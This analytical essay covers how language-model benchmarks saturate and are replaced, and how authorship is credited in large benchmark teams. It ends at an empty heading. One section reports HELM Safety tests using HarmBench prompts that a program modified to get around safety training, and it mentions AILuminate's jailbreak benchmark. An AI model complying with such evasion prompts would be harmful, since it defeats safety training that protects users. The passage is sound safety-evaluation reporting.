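Most of BIG-bench's 204 tasks were probably unnecessary for ranking models by general ability, but an average is a poor measure of rare skills. If a model's score on one task falls from 80% to zero, its BIG-bench average falls by only about 0.4 percentage points, and few readers would notice. Yet that one result could determine whether the model is useful to someone who needs it to work in a minority language or recognise a rare medical condition. Liang and colleagues declined to reduce HELM to a single accuracy ranking for a similar reason. They wanted people with different values and needs to be able to prefer different models, although they accept that single scores are practical when someone has to make a decision.

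Researchers have to run many uninformative tasks to find the informative ones. Ye and colleagues needed the whole collection of BIG-bench results to find their set of eight tasks, and Liang and colleagues suggest that a broad evaluation like HELM could help researchers design minimal ones. Ye and colleagues were surprised by the curves for the five tasks on which their network did worst. A small team that picked eight sensible tasks at the start would probably have missed such cases.

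The argument for breadth depends on people publishing and reading the results task by task. A developer who runs 204 tasks and reports only one average hides the results on rare skills. The argument also depends on the rare tasks being good, although their contributors may be the only people able to check them. Reviewers should spend more time on a task that is the only measure of a skill than on another logic puzzle, because there are no similar tasks to compare it with if its result is odd.

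## Scores over time: saturation and replacement

A task can measure a rare skill only while some models still lack it. Once all models have the skill, the task is saturated, however good its questions are.

Researchers stop using benchmarks for several reasons, and the reason matters when judging the builders. A benchmark may become saturated simply because models improved. A newer benchmark can replace one that still works well. A company may also withdraw its scores because test items got into its training data, and then how the builders released the items may be partly to blame. All three have happened to BIG-bench and its offshoots.

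### From BIG-bench to BBEH

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Organisers create the public project files |
| June 2022 | BIG-bench appears with 204 tasks |
| October 2022 | A smaller group publishes BBH, with 23 of the tasks |
| March 2023 | OpenAI leaves BIG-bench out of GPT-4's results because of contamination |
| July 2024 | Last change to the project files, in a record from March 2025 |
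| February 2025 | Twenty researchers, nearly all at Google, publish BBEH |

The first and fifth dates come from Ecosyste.ms, a website that tracks open-source software.

Suzgun and colleagues built BBH by discarding tasks according to rules summarised in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023). They dropped tasks that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human scores for comparison, and tasks that used anything other than multiple choice or exact match. They then dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater, which left 23.

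Only the last rule concerns difficulty. A task scored by a custom program would have been excluded even if it was harder than anything in BBH. BBH is therefore a set of tasks that are both hard and convenient to run, which partly explains why researchers came to prefer it to the full BIG-bench collection.

Whether a task met the last rule also depended on how people prompted the models. At first they showed a model a few questions with answers and then asked a new one. In step-by-step prompting, the examples also include the reasoning behind each answer, and the model writes out its own reasoning before answering. In the paper that introduced BBH, Suzgun and colleagues reported that step-by-step prompting raised the scores of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, above the average human rater's on 17 of the 23 tasks. If the earlier tests had used step-by-step prompts, most of the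 tasks in BBH would not have met the rule for including them.

The better prompts may not have taught Codex to reason. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the worked examples so that the reasoning was nonsense but the final answers were still right. In one example, the reasoning was that a double negative doesn't count because English does not allow it. Codex scored nearly as well on average with the nonsense as with valid reasoning, and better than with no reasoning. They also found that at least three of the original sets of examples already contained logical errors. They could afford to test only one model, so the result may not hold for others. Still, the result suggests that some of the early rise in BBH scores came from people learning how to get answers out of models they already had.

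Later gains came from new models. In February 2025, about 28 months after BBH was released, Kazemi and colleagues wrote that the best models scored above 90% on it and that developers had stopped including it in their reports on new models.

### Contamination in GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published nine months after BIG-bench's release, says in a footnote that parts of the benchmark had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data, so the company excluded BIG-bench from its results. OpenAI had people in the project and still let the files through despite the canary string, so the string was weak protection against companies with no connection to the project.

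OpenAI withdrew BIG-bench scores for one model, while other developers kept using BBH. Nobody outside those companies can tell how much of their later scores came from memorized test items. The low scores on BBEH don't resolve this, because its tasks are much harder as well as new. A fairer check would use new items as difficult as the old ones. A computer program could easily generate them for some BBH tasks, such as the true-or-false expressions, but tasks that people wrote by hand would take much more work.

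### How BBEH keeps scores low

Kazemi and colleagues tested each task in BBEH, BBH's harder successor, on two Google models and kept making the task harder until both scored below 70%. They acknowledge that this ties the benchmark to those two models' weaknesses and may make comparisons with other models unfair. The best general-purpose model scored 9.8% overall, and the best reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, scored 44.8%.

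These figures look lower than most readers would expect from the individual results, because they are harmonic means. For n task scores:

`harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)`

Suppose a model scores 90% on one task and 10% on another. Its ordinary average is 50%, but its harmonic mean is:

`2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18`

The low score dominates because 1/10 is nine times as large as 1/90. Kazemi and colleagues chose this average to reward models that are competent at everything. The formula can't be calculated with a score of zero, so they first add 1 to every task score, which turns 18% into about 19.6%.

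The harmonic mean is very sensitive to failures on single tasks. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, has an ordinary average of about 35% across the 23 tasks, higher than that of any of the general-purpose models. Its harmonic mean is only 6.8%, lower than two of theirs, largely because it scored zero on two tasks. If it had scored 10% on both, its harmonic mean would have been 14.9%, while its ordinary average would have risen by less than one percentage point.

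Some of the lowest scores reflect missing answers rather than wrong ones. Kazemi and colleagues found that most models that did worse than random guessing had run out of usable space for their reasoning and degenerated into text with no final answer. This is still a failure for someone who needs an answer, but it may disappear if a developer allows longer responses.

When each question is weighted equally, the two best scores on BBEH rise from the headline 9.8% and 44.8% to 23.9% and 54.2%. Random guessing scores about 8% on this measure, compared with about 22% on BBH. So BBEH left much more room for improvement than BBH, though less than its headline scores suggest.

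A team of 20 could replace a set of tasks from a collaboration of 450 partly because others had already done much of the work. The team took its list of skills to cover from BBH, and at least ten of the new tasks draw on datasets already published separately. An open call may be most valuable at the start, when nobody knows which kinds of task will be informative, and a small team can then rebuild the useful ones.

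### HELM's successive editions

HELM aged in a different way because its builders kept changing the tests. Its software treats scenarios, models and metrics as separate parts, so the Stanford team could assemble a new benchmark without starting again:

| Date | Edition | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | HELM, later called HELM Classic | 42 scenarios, seven kinds of measurement |
| December 2023 | HELM Lite | 10 scenarios, ability only |
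| May 2024 | MMLU | All 57 subjects of one exam |
| November 2024 | HELM Safety | 5 safety benchmarks |
| March 2025 | HELM Capabilities | 5 newer and harder scenarios |
| September 2025 | HELM Long Context | 5 tasks with very long inputs |
| December 2025 | HELM Arabic | 7 Arabic benchmarks |

The team also produced editions for vision, image generation, audio and medicine, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the front page of the software's documentation from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM).

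Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explain in *HELM Lite* why they made the first big cut to HELM. They found the original elegant and comprehensive but "quite heavyweight", so they tested each model with one set of worked examples instead of three, and dropped a search-engine scenario because it was so expensive. They also stopped measuring calibration because companies no longer revealed the probabilities behind many newer models' answers. A measurement that worked in 2022 had therefore become impossible for many of the most important models a year later, for a reason unrelated to saturation.

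For HELM Lite, the team also stopped altering the test questions to measure robustness and fairness, since these scores had mostly risen and fallen with accuracy. That makes sense for ranking models, but the size of a drop also matters. In the first edition of HELM, one model lost more than 30 points on questions about stories when the team altered the text. A reader of HELM Lite could not tell whether a new model had the same problem.

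The cuts made room for scenarios on medicine, law and translation. But HELM Lite also shortened some tests and used only 5 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) later reported results for all 57, because companies were reporting MMLU scores obtained with different prompts. The team also kept adding models to existing editions. For example, two HELM Lite updates listed in Stanford CRFM's *Releases* added results for models such as Llama 3 and Mistral Medium.

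### When a ranking hides saturation

By May 2025, the best models scored above 90% on several of HELM Lite's scenarios, including both of its mathematics tests. A reader who looked only at the headline ranking might not have noticed, because HELM Lite ranked models by mean win rate, the average share of rivals that a model beats. Suppose three models get these scores on every scenario:

| Model | Score | Mean win rate |
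|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% |
| B | 96.5% | 50% |
| C | 96% | 0% |

The three models are almost equally good, but their win rates range from 0% to 100%. A benchmark's ranking can appear to show large differences between leading models even when the benchmark is nearly useless for separating them.

Xu, Mai and Liang (2025), in *HELM Capabilities*, replaced the win rate with an ordinary average to make rankings more stable. The average also makes saturation visible. They chose one scenario for each of five abilities and avoided tests on which leading models already scored very highly. All five dated from November 2023 or later, at least a year after HELM's first release.

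In the first results, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best average, 67.9%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.5 points behind. If every scenario were scored pass or fail, the sampling error of a model's average would be roughly 0.8 points, which is larger than that gap. So a benchmark can fail to separate the top two models long before either approaches a perfect score, if they are about equally good.

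The later editions show that parts of a benchmark can saturate at very different speeds. In the results for HELM Long Context, Stanford CRFM (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 97% on multiple-choice questions about the plots of novels, so that task was already close to saturation when the edition came out. No model scored above 25.6% on another task, which required finding and returning one of several similar passages in a long conversation.

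HELM Safety had this problem from the start. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, tested 24 models and noted "potential saturation" among the best ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top model overall, scored 98.1% on HarmBench, the hardest of the five safety tests. They then ran some of the models on versions of the HarmBench prompts that a program had modified to get around safety training:

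| Model | Original prompts | Modified prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.1% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.9% | 76.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.3% | 28.1% |

The order of the models changed too. GPT-4o mini was behind GPT-4 Turbo on the original prompts and well ahead of it on the modified ones. When a safety benchmark looks saturated, its builders should therefore try stronger attacks before concluding that the systems are safe.

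According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, three and a half years after its launch. The old scores remain available, but the leaderboards will receive no new evaluations, so buyers can't use them to compare the latest models. HELM Capabilities went out of date because its team stopped adding results, whether or not models had already saturated its scenarios. Volunteers fix significant problems when they have time, but scenarios may stop working as companies change or retire the models and services that HELM's software connects to.

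### AILuminate's moving standard

The HELM team originally planned to cover safety through its partnership with MLCommons. MLCommons released a trial version of its safety benchmark, v0.5, in April 2024 and AILuminate 1.0 that December, a month after HELM Safety came out. Later releases include a French edition in February 2025 and, in October 2025, a trial benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a system's safety training.

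AILuminate's grades are meant to stay useful as systems improve, since most of them depend on the reference system's rate of violating responses. Ghosh and colleagues give these cut-offs:

| Grade | Rate of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference system's rate |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate |
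| Fair | From one and a half to about three times the reference rate |
| Poor | About three times the reference rate or more |

Suppose 96 of a chatbot's 12,000 responses, or 0.8%, violate the standard. If the reference system's rate is 2%, the ratio is 0.8/2, or 0.4, and the chatbot's grade is "Very Good". If MLCommons later adopts a better reference system with a rate of 1%, the ratio rises to 0.8 and the same chatbot's grade falls to "Good". It would need fewer than 60 violating responses to be graded "Very Good" again.

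This works rather like grading on a curve. It encourages companies to keep improving, and top grades don't become common merely because the whole industry has become a little safer. But a grade means little unless readers know which version of the benchmark produced it. A customer who sees a product fall from "Very Good" to "Good" might conclude that it has become more dangerous when it hasn't changed. HELM's win rate had a similar weakness, but any new model could shift it, whereas MLCommons decides when to change the reference and can announce the change.

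The scale can still saturate. To be graded "Very Good", a system needs a rate below half the reference rate. Once the reference rate falls to 0.2%, that means a rate below 0.1%, which already qualifies as "Excellent", so no system can be graded "Very Good". MLCommons would then have to write harder prompts or lower the fixed limit of 0.1%, and a lower limit would make the judges' false alarms an even bigger problem.

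### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

In early 2025, the best score on the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam was 13.4%. By September 2026, the best reported score was 61.4%. The two scores may not cover exactly the same questions, but that would not explain a 48-point difference.

The exam is probably closer to saturation than it appears from the 61.4% score. If the estimated 15.4% of answers that experts disputed before release are all wrong, a perfect model would score 84.6%, and 61.4% is 73% of that. Models tuned to the exam could score higher by learning its mistakes, so scores much above 85% could reflect that tuning as well as ability.

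AI models solved the hardest problems in FrontierMath, which was built by a smaller team, much faster. Tier 4, its hardest section, appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, 14 months after the section appeared.

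The two scores come from different problem sets, because Epoch AI's corrections of June 2026 left 43 problems in Tier 4. But the corrections can explain only part of the rise. Even if 42% of Tier 4's problems were faulty, as in FrontierMath as a whole, and the best model of 2025 had solved all of the faulty ones without receiving credit, its true score would have been only about 47%. The actual effect of the corrections was almost certainly much smaller.

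Comparisons like these are also rough because companies often run the tests themselves, with their own prompts and settings. When Xu and colleagues collected published results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they found scores between 51% and 72% for what was nominally the same Qwen model. A history that combines scores from several sources can easily show a rise of 10 or 20 points that doesn't come from better models. Much larger rises, such as those from 5% to 97.6% or from 13.4% to 61.4%, are less affected.

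### Did the large teams' benchmarks age faster?

| Benchmark | Builders | Change in best scores | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Small group, using tasks from about 450 authors | From below the average human on every task to above 90% overall | About 28 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Nearly 1,000 contributors | From 13.4% to 61.4% | About 20 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Just over 20 authors, plus outside mathematicians | From about 5% to 97.6% | 14 months |

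There is no sign among these benchmarks that those from large teams saturate faster, and the benchmark from the smallest team saturated first. SuperGLUE, an older and smaller collection of tasks, had also saturated quickly.

These cases don't show that large teams make benchmarks last longer, however, because there are only a few of them and they started at different times. Models may have been improving faster when FrontierMath appeared than when BBH did. In Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single measure of ability, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. How often the lead changes isn't quite the same as how quickly the best score rises, but a benchmark released in 2025 probably faced more new leaders per year than one released in 2022.

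Subject matter was probably even more important. Developers can check mathematical answers automatically, which makes it relatively easy to train models on mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam covers more than 100 subjects, and in some of them the correct answer is much harder to establish.

BBEH offers a cleaner comparison, because the same models took all of its tasks at the same time. Kazemi and colleagues compared GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, with o3-mini, a reasoning model from the same company:

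| BBEH task | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 6.5% | 90.0% |
| Finding meeting times in several calendars | 0.0% | 68.5% |
| Judging causes | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Choosing the funniest cartoon caption | 23.0% | 16.0% |
| Recognising sarcasm | 38.5% | 24.0% |

The reasoning model was far better at counting and planning, no better at judging causes, and worse at humour and sarcasm. A benchmark made entirely of counting and planning problems would have lost most of its difficulty when this one new kind of model arrived, while one that also tested humour would have kept some. An open call should therefore make a collection last longer if it brings in a wider range of tasks than a small team would have thought of, even if many of those tasks saturate quickly. But this depends on later selection keeping that range, and BBH's rules favoured tasks that a computer could easily mark.

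A low score on a task like cartoon captions may reflect weak models or disagreement about the right answers. Because taste varies, the task may have a low ceiling, and a benchmark could appear to last a long time only because people dispute its answers. Builders can distinguish the two cases by measuring how often knowledgeable people agree with the stored answer. If they agree 95% of the time and models score 20%, models still have a lot of room to improve.

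Upkeep can correct a benchmark and keep its results current, but it can't prevent saturation. Research on large teams led to the prediction that volunteers would stop maintaining a benchmark within about two years, while funded projects would continue. BIG-bench fits this prediction fairly well. The last change to its files in the March 2025 record came 25 months after release, with 107 reported issues still open. The record doesn't show whether that change was a correction or a trivial edit. HELM received new editions for over three years before volunteers took over.

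But FrontierMath's builders were still correcting it three months before models finished Tier 4, so neglect can't explain why it stopped distinguishing between the best models. BBH's tasks would probably have saturated even if all 450 BIG-bench authors had kept maintaining them. With more upkeep, though, BIG-bench's organisers could have added harder tasks themselves, as they had originally intended, instead of leaving that to a team at a company whose own models would be tested on them.

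## Contribution records: who did the work and who became an author

Maintaining a benchmark after its paper comes out rarely earns anyone authorship, because the author list is nearly final by then. Employers and funders judge researchers partly by their papers, so the rules for authorship affect which work people are willing to do. The four projects left very different records of who did what, and HELM's is by far the most detailed.

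### HELM's fifty job descriptions

In an appendix to the HELM paper, Liang and colleagues describe what each of the 50 authors did. Symbols beside the names also mark three people as lead authors and six as major contributors. Sorting the other 41 entries by the work they mention gives a rough picture:

| Kind of credit | People |
|---|---|
| Lead author | 3 |
| Major contributor | 6 |
| Guidance or supervision only | 5 |
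| Work on one scenario only | 5 |
| Other work, such as several scenarios, a metric or computing support | 31 |

The three leads were Tony Lee, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang. Lee managed and ran all the experiments, added support for most of the models, implemented the toxicity metrics and built the core software for running tests. Bommasani wrote most of the paper and led the team that worked on harms. Liang managed the project, designed its basic concepts and wrote the first version of the code. By contrast, Bobby Yan implemented a single scenario, and another author is listed only as providing overall guidance on the project.

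Research on large teams led to the prediction that the most active tenth of contributors would do more than half of the recorded work. For HELM, a tenth is five people. The appendix doesn't give hours, so any estimate needs assumptions. Suppose the leads worked 2,000 hours each over the year, the major contributors 500 each and everyone else 100 each:

`3 × 2,000 + 6 × 500 + 41 × 100 = 13,100`

The three leads and two of the major contributors would then account for 7,000 hours, or 53%. If the other 41 people averaged 200 hours instead, the share would fall to 41%. Both are far above the 25% that would refute the prediction, but the evidence isn't enough to tell whether the true share is above half.

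A few people did most of the writing and ran most of the experiments, while dozens implemented scenarios. Scenarios are easy to divide up because someone can implement a legal test without knowing how the mathematics tests work. Even so, five people's entries mention WikiFact, the test of factual knowledge, and one of those people annotated and prepared its data.

The entries overlap too much to show what percentage of the work each person did. Lee ran all the experiments, but Jue Wang also ran evaluations on all the open models. Two people are each credited with the code that adds typos to questions, and a reader can't tell whether they shared the job or one rewrote the other's work.

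The order of the 41 unmarked authors doesn't show how much each contributed either, because they are listed alphabetically by first name. Yifan Mai, who built core software for HELM's long-term maintenance and co-wrote the announcements of later editions, is third from last. A short entry is also weak evidence of a researcher's ability. Mirac Suzgun's HELM entry covers one scenario, but he was also first author on the paper that introduced BBH.

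### BIG-bench's extra names

The reported number of BIG-bench authors has changed over time. An abstract of the project's paper, *Beyond the Imitation Game*, on the website of a research group in Rome gives 442. Synced reported 444 in June 2022, and both Kearns's paper and AIOZ's *BIG-bench*, a technology vendor's guide to the dataset, give the later figure of 450. All of these sources except Kearns also give the number of tasks, which is 204 in each.

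The author list grew by eight names without any extra tasks. An increase of less than 2% is weak evidence for or against authorship inflation. The organisers may have added people they had forgotten, or people who helped with the experiments instead of writing tasks.

An accepted task was probably the usual route to authorship, since the abstract says the authors contributed the tasks. There may have been other routes, because the ICLR workshop announcement also invited researchers to contribute and test their own models, and it doesn't state what would earn authorship.

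On average, there were just over two authors per task:

`450 / 204 = 2.2`

Very different ways of working could produce this average. If 100 people each wrote one task alone, the other 350 could have written the remaining 104 in groups of three or four. The group in Rome lists six of its members under the abstract, so a single laboratory may account for several names on one task. Some people may have written several tasks, and others none.

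The work per task also varied. AIOZ hosts 167 of the tasks as plain files of questions and answers, while some contributors had to write whole programs.

Repository histories could in principle show who did more. On GitHub, people propose changes to a project's files through pull requests, which the organisers accept or reject. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / google / BIG-bench issue stats* lists 91 pull requests, 81 of them accepted, from 24 people. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about 5% of the authors proposed all the changes.

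These statistics are almost certainly incomplete. 81 accepted changes are unlikely to have brought in 204 tasks as well as the code to run them. The same page lists only 9 issues in total, whereas the project record on Ecosyste.ms shows 107 open ones. The 9 issues and 91 pull requests add up to 100, so the site may have stopped counting there. The 24 people may be only those who were active in the project's first weeks.

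Even a complete commit history would miss much of the work. Programmers save changes as commits, each under someone's name, so if six people design a task together and one uploads it, the history may show only one contributor. A reviewer who notices a wrong answer leaves a comment, without making a commit. The human raters answered questions without changing the files, and the teams at Google and OpenAI ran models on their companies' computers.

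Counting lines of code would be even more misleading. A short program can generate thousands of logic puzzles, while an expert may need a week to write 100 good questions about mythology. Commit data would therefore tend to overstate programmers' contributions relative to those of subject experts.

### AILuminate's random order

The AILuminate paper, by Ghosh and colleagues, lists 102 names. According to a note on its title page, the main authors come first, then the contributors, and finally the three chairs. Within each group the order is random, except for the first two and last three names on the list. A gap in the list suggests that there are 22 main authors and 77 contributors.

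With random order, nobody has to decide whether the 40th author did slightly more than the 41st, which would take time and cause resentment without telling readers much. It also avoids the unfairness of alphabetical order, which puts the same people near the end every time. In a consortium that includes competing companies, random order also means that no company can complain about its employees' positions.

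Readers can't tell what three quarters of the authors did. A contributor might have led a difficult piece of research or attended a few meetings. The working group had eight workstreams with volunteer leads, so it could have printed a workstream beside each name without ranking anyone. This would have taken about as much space as the list of affiliations.

Random order doesn't remove the advantage of being listed first, because other researchers will usually cite the paper as "Ghosh et al.", regardless of the note about the names that follow.

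The author list also doesn't identify the paid prompt writers and raters. Payment is a reasonable substitute for authorship if they don't want academic careers. But readers can't tell from the list what expertise went into a prompt about, say, financial advice.

### How much work earns a place

Humanity's Last Exam had one of the lowest thresholds for authorship, a single accepted question. Contributors averaged about 2.5 public questions each. One question makes up 0.04% of the public exam, whereas the average BIG-bench task makes up about 0.5% of BIG-bench.

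Meeting the threshold still took some effort, because most attempted questions failed the exam's screening against models. An expert who drew on years of fieldwork to write one excellent question may have contributed more to the exam than someone who submitted ten routine ones.

Other fields haven't settled on a threshold either. Coles, DeBruine and colleagues (2023), in *‘Big team’ science challenges us to reconsider authorship*, a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour*, point out that rules differ between teams, institutions, disciplines and cultures. These four examples run from strict to lenient:

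| Organisation or project | What earns authorship |
|---|---|
| International Committee of Medical Journal Editors | Substantial writing, substantial other work, approval of the final text and accountability for all of it |
| Terminal-Bench | Six points, for example for three accepted tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | One accepted question |
| Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training | The project credits every contribution, whatever its size |

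The medical editors' rule would exclude most benchmark contributors. Bommasani wrote most of the HELM paper, so many of the other 49 authors probably wrote little of it. Someone who implemented one scenario also can't sensibly answer for all 42. The rule makes more sense for a clinical trial with a dozen authors than for a project with hundreds of separate parts.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents that work through a computer's command line, uses points to decide who is eligible for co-authorship. According to *Contributing*, the project's guide for volunteers, an accepted task earns 2 points, engineering work earns between 1 and 6, and connecting an existing dataset so that users can run it through Terminal-Bench earns 6. Anyone with 6 points becomes eligible. A volunteer with two accepted tasks and one point for engineering has only 5, and may get a mention in the acknowledgements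 instead.

A rule like this can shorten an author list dramatically. If each of BIG-bench's 204 tasks had earned 2 points and nothing else had counted, the most people who could have qualified is:

`204 × 2 / 6 = 68`

The calculation shows only how strongly the length of an author list depends on the authorship rule. It isn't a fair measure of who deserved authorship of BIG-bench, because a BIG-bench task contains many items, while a Terminal-Bench task is a single problem with its own software environment, solution and tests.

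A points system favors work that is easy to count. According to the guide, the leads will also consider anyone who has spent at least 15 hours on the project. If 15 hours are equivalent to 6 points, a 2-point task is equivalent to about five hours. Someone who can finish an acceptable task in two hours therefore has a much quicker route to authorship than someone who fixes bugs, and has little reason to spend another three hours improving the task. Splitting one idea into three similar tasks would be even quicker.

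The project is partly protected against this because it refuses tasks that are too easy or too similar to existing ones, and awards points only after accepting the work. The leads can also give extra points and have the final say on authorship and author order. That lets them reward work the points table doesn't cover, but it weakens the main attraction of a points system, that volunteers know in advance what they will get.

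### Film credits for science

Another remedy is to describe each person's role instead of arguing about who counts as an author. Coles and colleagues compare this to film credits. The best-known scheme is the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, which Allen and colleagues introduced in 2014. It has 14 categories, so a researcher can record that she analysed the data and made the charts but didn't write or edit the paper. If enough journals collected this information, an employer could search for people who have done a particular role.

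Under CRediT, the commentary's own author list credits Nicholas Coles with developing the ideas, writing the first draft and revising it, and the other four authors with developing the ideas and revising the text. These roles show who wrote the draft, but not how much each of the other four contributed to the ideas or the revisions.

The problem gets worse with more people. Lee and Yan both wrote software for HELM, so a "software" label would fit both the person who built the core system and the person who added one scenario. HELM's free-text descriptions show the difference in scale much better, but a computer can't easily search or compare them, so a good record would include both a standard label and a sentence of explanation.

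Large teams normally ask members to report their own contributions. Coles and colleagues describe a study of first impressions of faces, in which 243 researchers gathered data in 44 countries. Tracking everyone's work centrally would have required expensive systems, so the organisers relied on self-reports. People can exaggerate what they did or leave out what others did, and Coles and colleagues are particularly concerned about researchers from rich countries who fail to acknowledge collaborators in poorer ones.

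Recording contributions should be easier for benchmark builders than for psychologists. Each question or task is a separate item with a known contributor, so the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam could quickly count each person's accepted questions. When a psychologist recruits participants through a colleague's student, there is no similar record of the student's work.

Good records would also help with the career problem that Donna Ginther and her co-authors found among junior members of large teams. HELM's appendix lets an employer see what a junior researcher did, but the employer has to look it up because a list of publications and citations won't show it.

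### What one author gets from 1,000 citations

Long lists have a large effect on citation counts, and its direction depends on the counting method. Full counting gives every author all of a paper's citations. Fractional counting divides the citations equally among the authors:

`credit per author = citations / number of authors`

Here are three invented papers, two of them with the same number of authors as BIG-bench and HELM:

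| Authors | Citations | Credit per author, full counting | Credit per author, fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Full counting gives each author on the first paper 100 times as much credit as the solo author, while fractional counting gives the solo author more than four times as much as each of them. Full counting also turns the first paper's 1,000 citations into 450,000 units of credit, which makes a field with large teams look far more productive than one without them.

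Under full counting, adding authors takes no credit from the existing ones. If a paper with 1,000 citations had 450 authors instead of 442, each would still get credit for all 1,000. Under fractional counting, which divides the citations equally, each author's share would fall only from 2.26 to 2.22. In a team of two, though, adding a third author would cut each original member's share by a third. Organisers of very large projects therefore have little selfish reason under either method to leave anyone off the author list.

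Dividing citations equally among authors is also inaccurate. If a 50-author paper has 1,000 citations, this method gives 20 to the person who ran all the experiments and 20 to the person who gave general advice. If the shares were weighted so that three leads split half the credit, each lead would get about 167 citations and each of the other 47 authors would get about 11. But the choice of half is arbitrary, and if the formula affected people's careers, they would have a strong reason to argue about who counts as a lead. For hiring, it would be better to read the contribution statement than to calculate any of these numbers.

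### Inflation or overdue credit?

Critics of authorship inflation point to a problem with citations and to the risk that, when hundreds of people sign a paper, none of them will feel responsible for it. The citation problem is easier to fix.

A small error in the AILuminate paper illustrates the risk. The entries in its appendix on precautions are dated 30 January 2015, five years before MLCommons existed. This is presumably a typo for 2025 and does no harm, but it appears repeatedly in a paper with 102 authors.

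Beside each way the benchmark could fail, the same appendix names "Peter and Kurt" as the people who vouch for the answers. The author list has one Peter and one Kurt (Peter Mattson and Kurt Bollacker), so readers know whom to ask. This is a good idea, because a paper with many authors can still make responsibility clear if a few named people answer for each part. In an open call, the natural people to name are whoever wrote the task and the reviewer who approved it.

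It's less realistic to expect every author to stand behind the whole paper. Suppose each author has an independent 1% chance of seriously disagreeing with one of its conclusions. In a team of five, the chance that at least one person disagrees is about 5%. In a team of 450, it is:

`1 − 0.99⁴⁵⁰ = 0.989`

If every author must agree with everything in a paper, someone will almost certainly have to sign a claim they reject or give up credit for their work. Coles and colleagues suggest dropping this rule and letting journals publish dissenting opinions. The Many Smiles Collaboration, which tested whether facial expressions affect emotions, planned a supplement for such opinions. The disagreements were small enough to describe in the main paper, but the plan reassured contributors that they would get credit even if they objected. Large teams could also appoint a neutral mediator.

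These proposals are sensible. But if authorship doesn't imply agreement, readers can take 450 names on a benchmark paper as evidence that many people helped, not that 450 experts endorse the results.

The argument for long author lists is that strict ones leave out essential work. Coles and colleagues give the example of systems that make research data easy to find and reuse. If building these systems never earns authorship, researchers will have little reason to learn how to do it. The argument is especially strong for benchmarks, because their main product is data and software, which the paper largely just describes. It would be perverse to grant authorship for writing the paper but not for writing the benchmark's questions.

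HELM is fairly good evidence against the stronger versions of the charge that author lists are inflated. Nearly all of its 50 authors have at least one concrete task beside their names, and five are credited only with guidance. Those five may have given a lot of useful advice, but a sceptical reader would question their entries before those of people who implemented a single scenario, because anyone can check that work.

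An earlier prediction was that one small contribution would earn authorship and that readers wouldn't be able to tell what most of the authors did. Small contributions did earn some people authorship of HELM, but readers can find out what those contributions were. The second part of the prediction holds for AILuminate, where readers can't tell what most of the 77 contributors did.

### Missing evidence on gaming

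A low threshold for authorship might attract people who do the minimum to get their names on a well-known paper. Coles and colleagues think large projects could be "fertile grounds for questionable authorship practices", but they don't estimate how common these practices are. They call for research to measure both exaggerated and unacknowledged contributions.

Humanity's Last Exam provides some indirect evidence. Its organisers found a link between low acceptance rates and faulty questions, which suggests that some people submitted many weak ones. This doesn't show that they wanted authorship, because the organisers also offered cash prizes. Some may also have worked very hard but misjudged what makes a good question.

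A points system makes it possible to check whether contributors do only the minimum. If many Terminal-Bench volunteers stopped at exactly 6 points and very few at 5 or 7, the threshold would clearly be influencing how much people do. But stopping at 6 wouldn't make their tasks bad, and that result might suit a project that needs a few good tasks from each of many people.

For benchmarks, it matters more whether people who barely qualify for authorship write worse questions. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam could test this by using their own records and the results of Alibaba's audit to compare questions from people who had only one accepted with questions from people who had ten or more. They would have to compare within subjects, since chemists may have submitted more questions than classicists and chemistry may be harder to check. If the error rates were similar, there would be little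 reason to raise the threshold for authorship. If single-question contributors had twice the error rate, requiring three accepted questions might improve the exam, but it would also exclude some specialists who had only one good question.

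## Organisational and funding records: who decides and who pays

A person can earn authorship of a benchmark without having any say over its rules. Control belongs to the people who set the scope, run the models, hold the data and can change the rules later. In the four projects, most of these people did not write the questions.

| Project | Who set the scope | Who ran the models | Who holds the data | Who can change the rules |
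|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | Organisers set criteria, contributors proposed tasks | Teams at Google and OpenAI | Public files in Google's GitHub account | People with rights over that account |
| HELM | Stanford team | Stanford team, with access from companies | Public prompts and responses | Stanford team |
| AILuminate | Working group, by consensus | MLCommons | MLCommons, mostly in confidence | Working group and MLCommons |
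| Humanity's Last Exam | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | The organisers | Public questions, plus a private set that the organisers keep | The organisers |

### Access to models in BIG-bench

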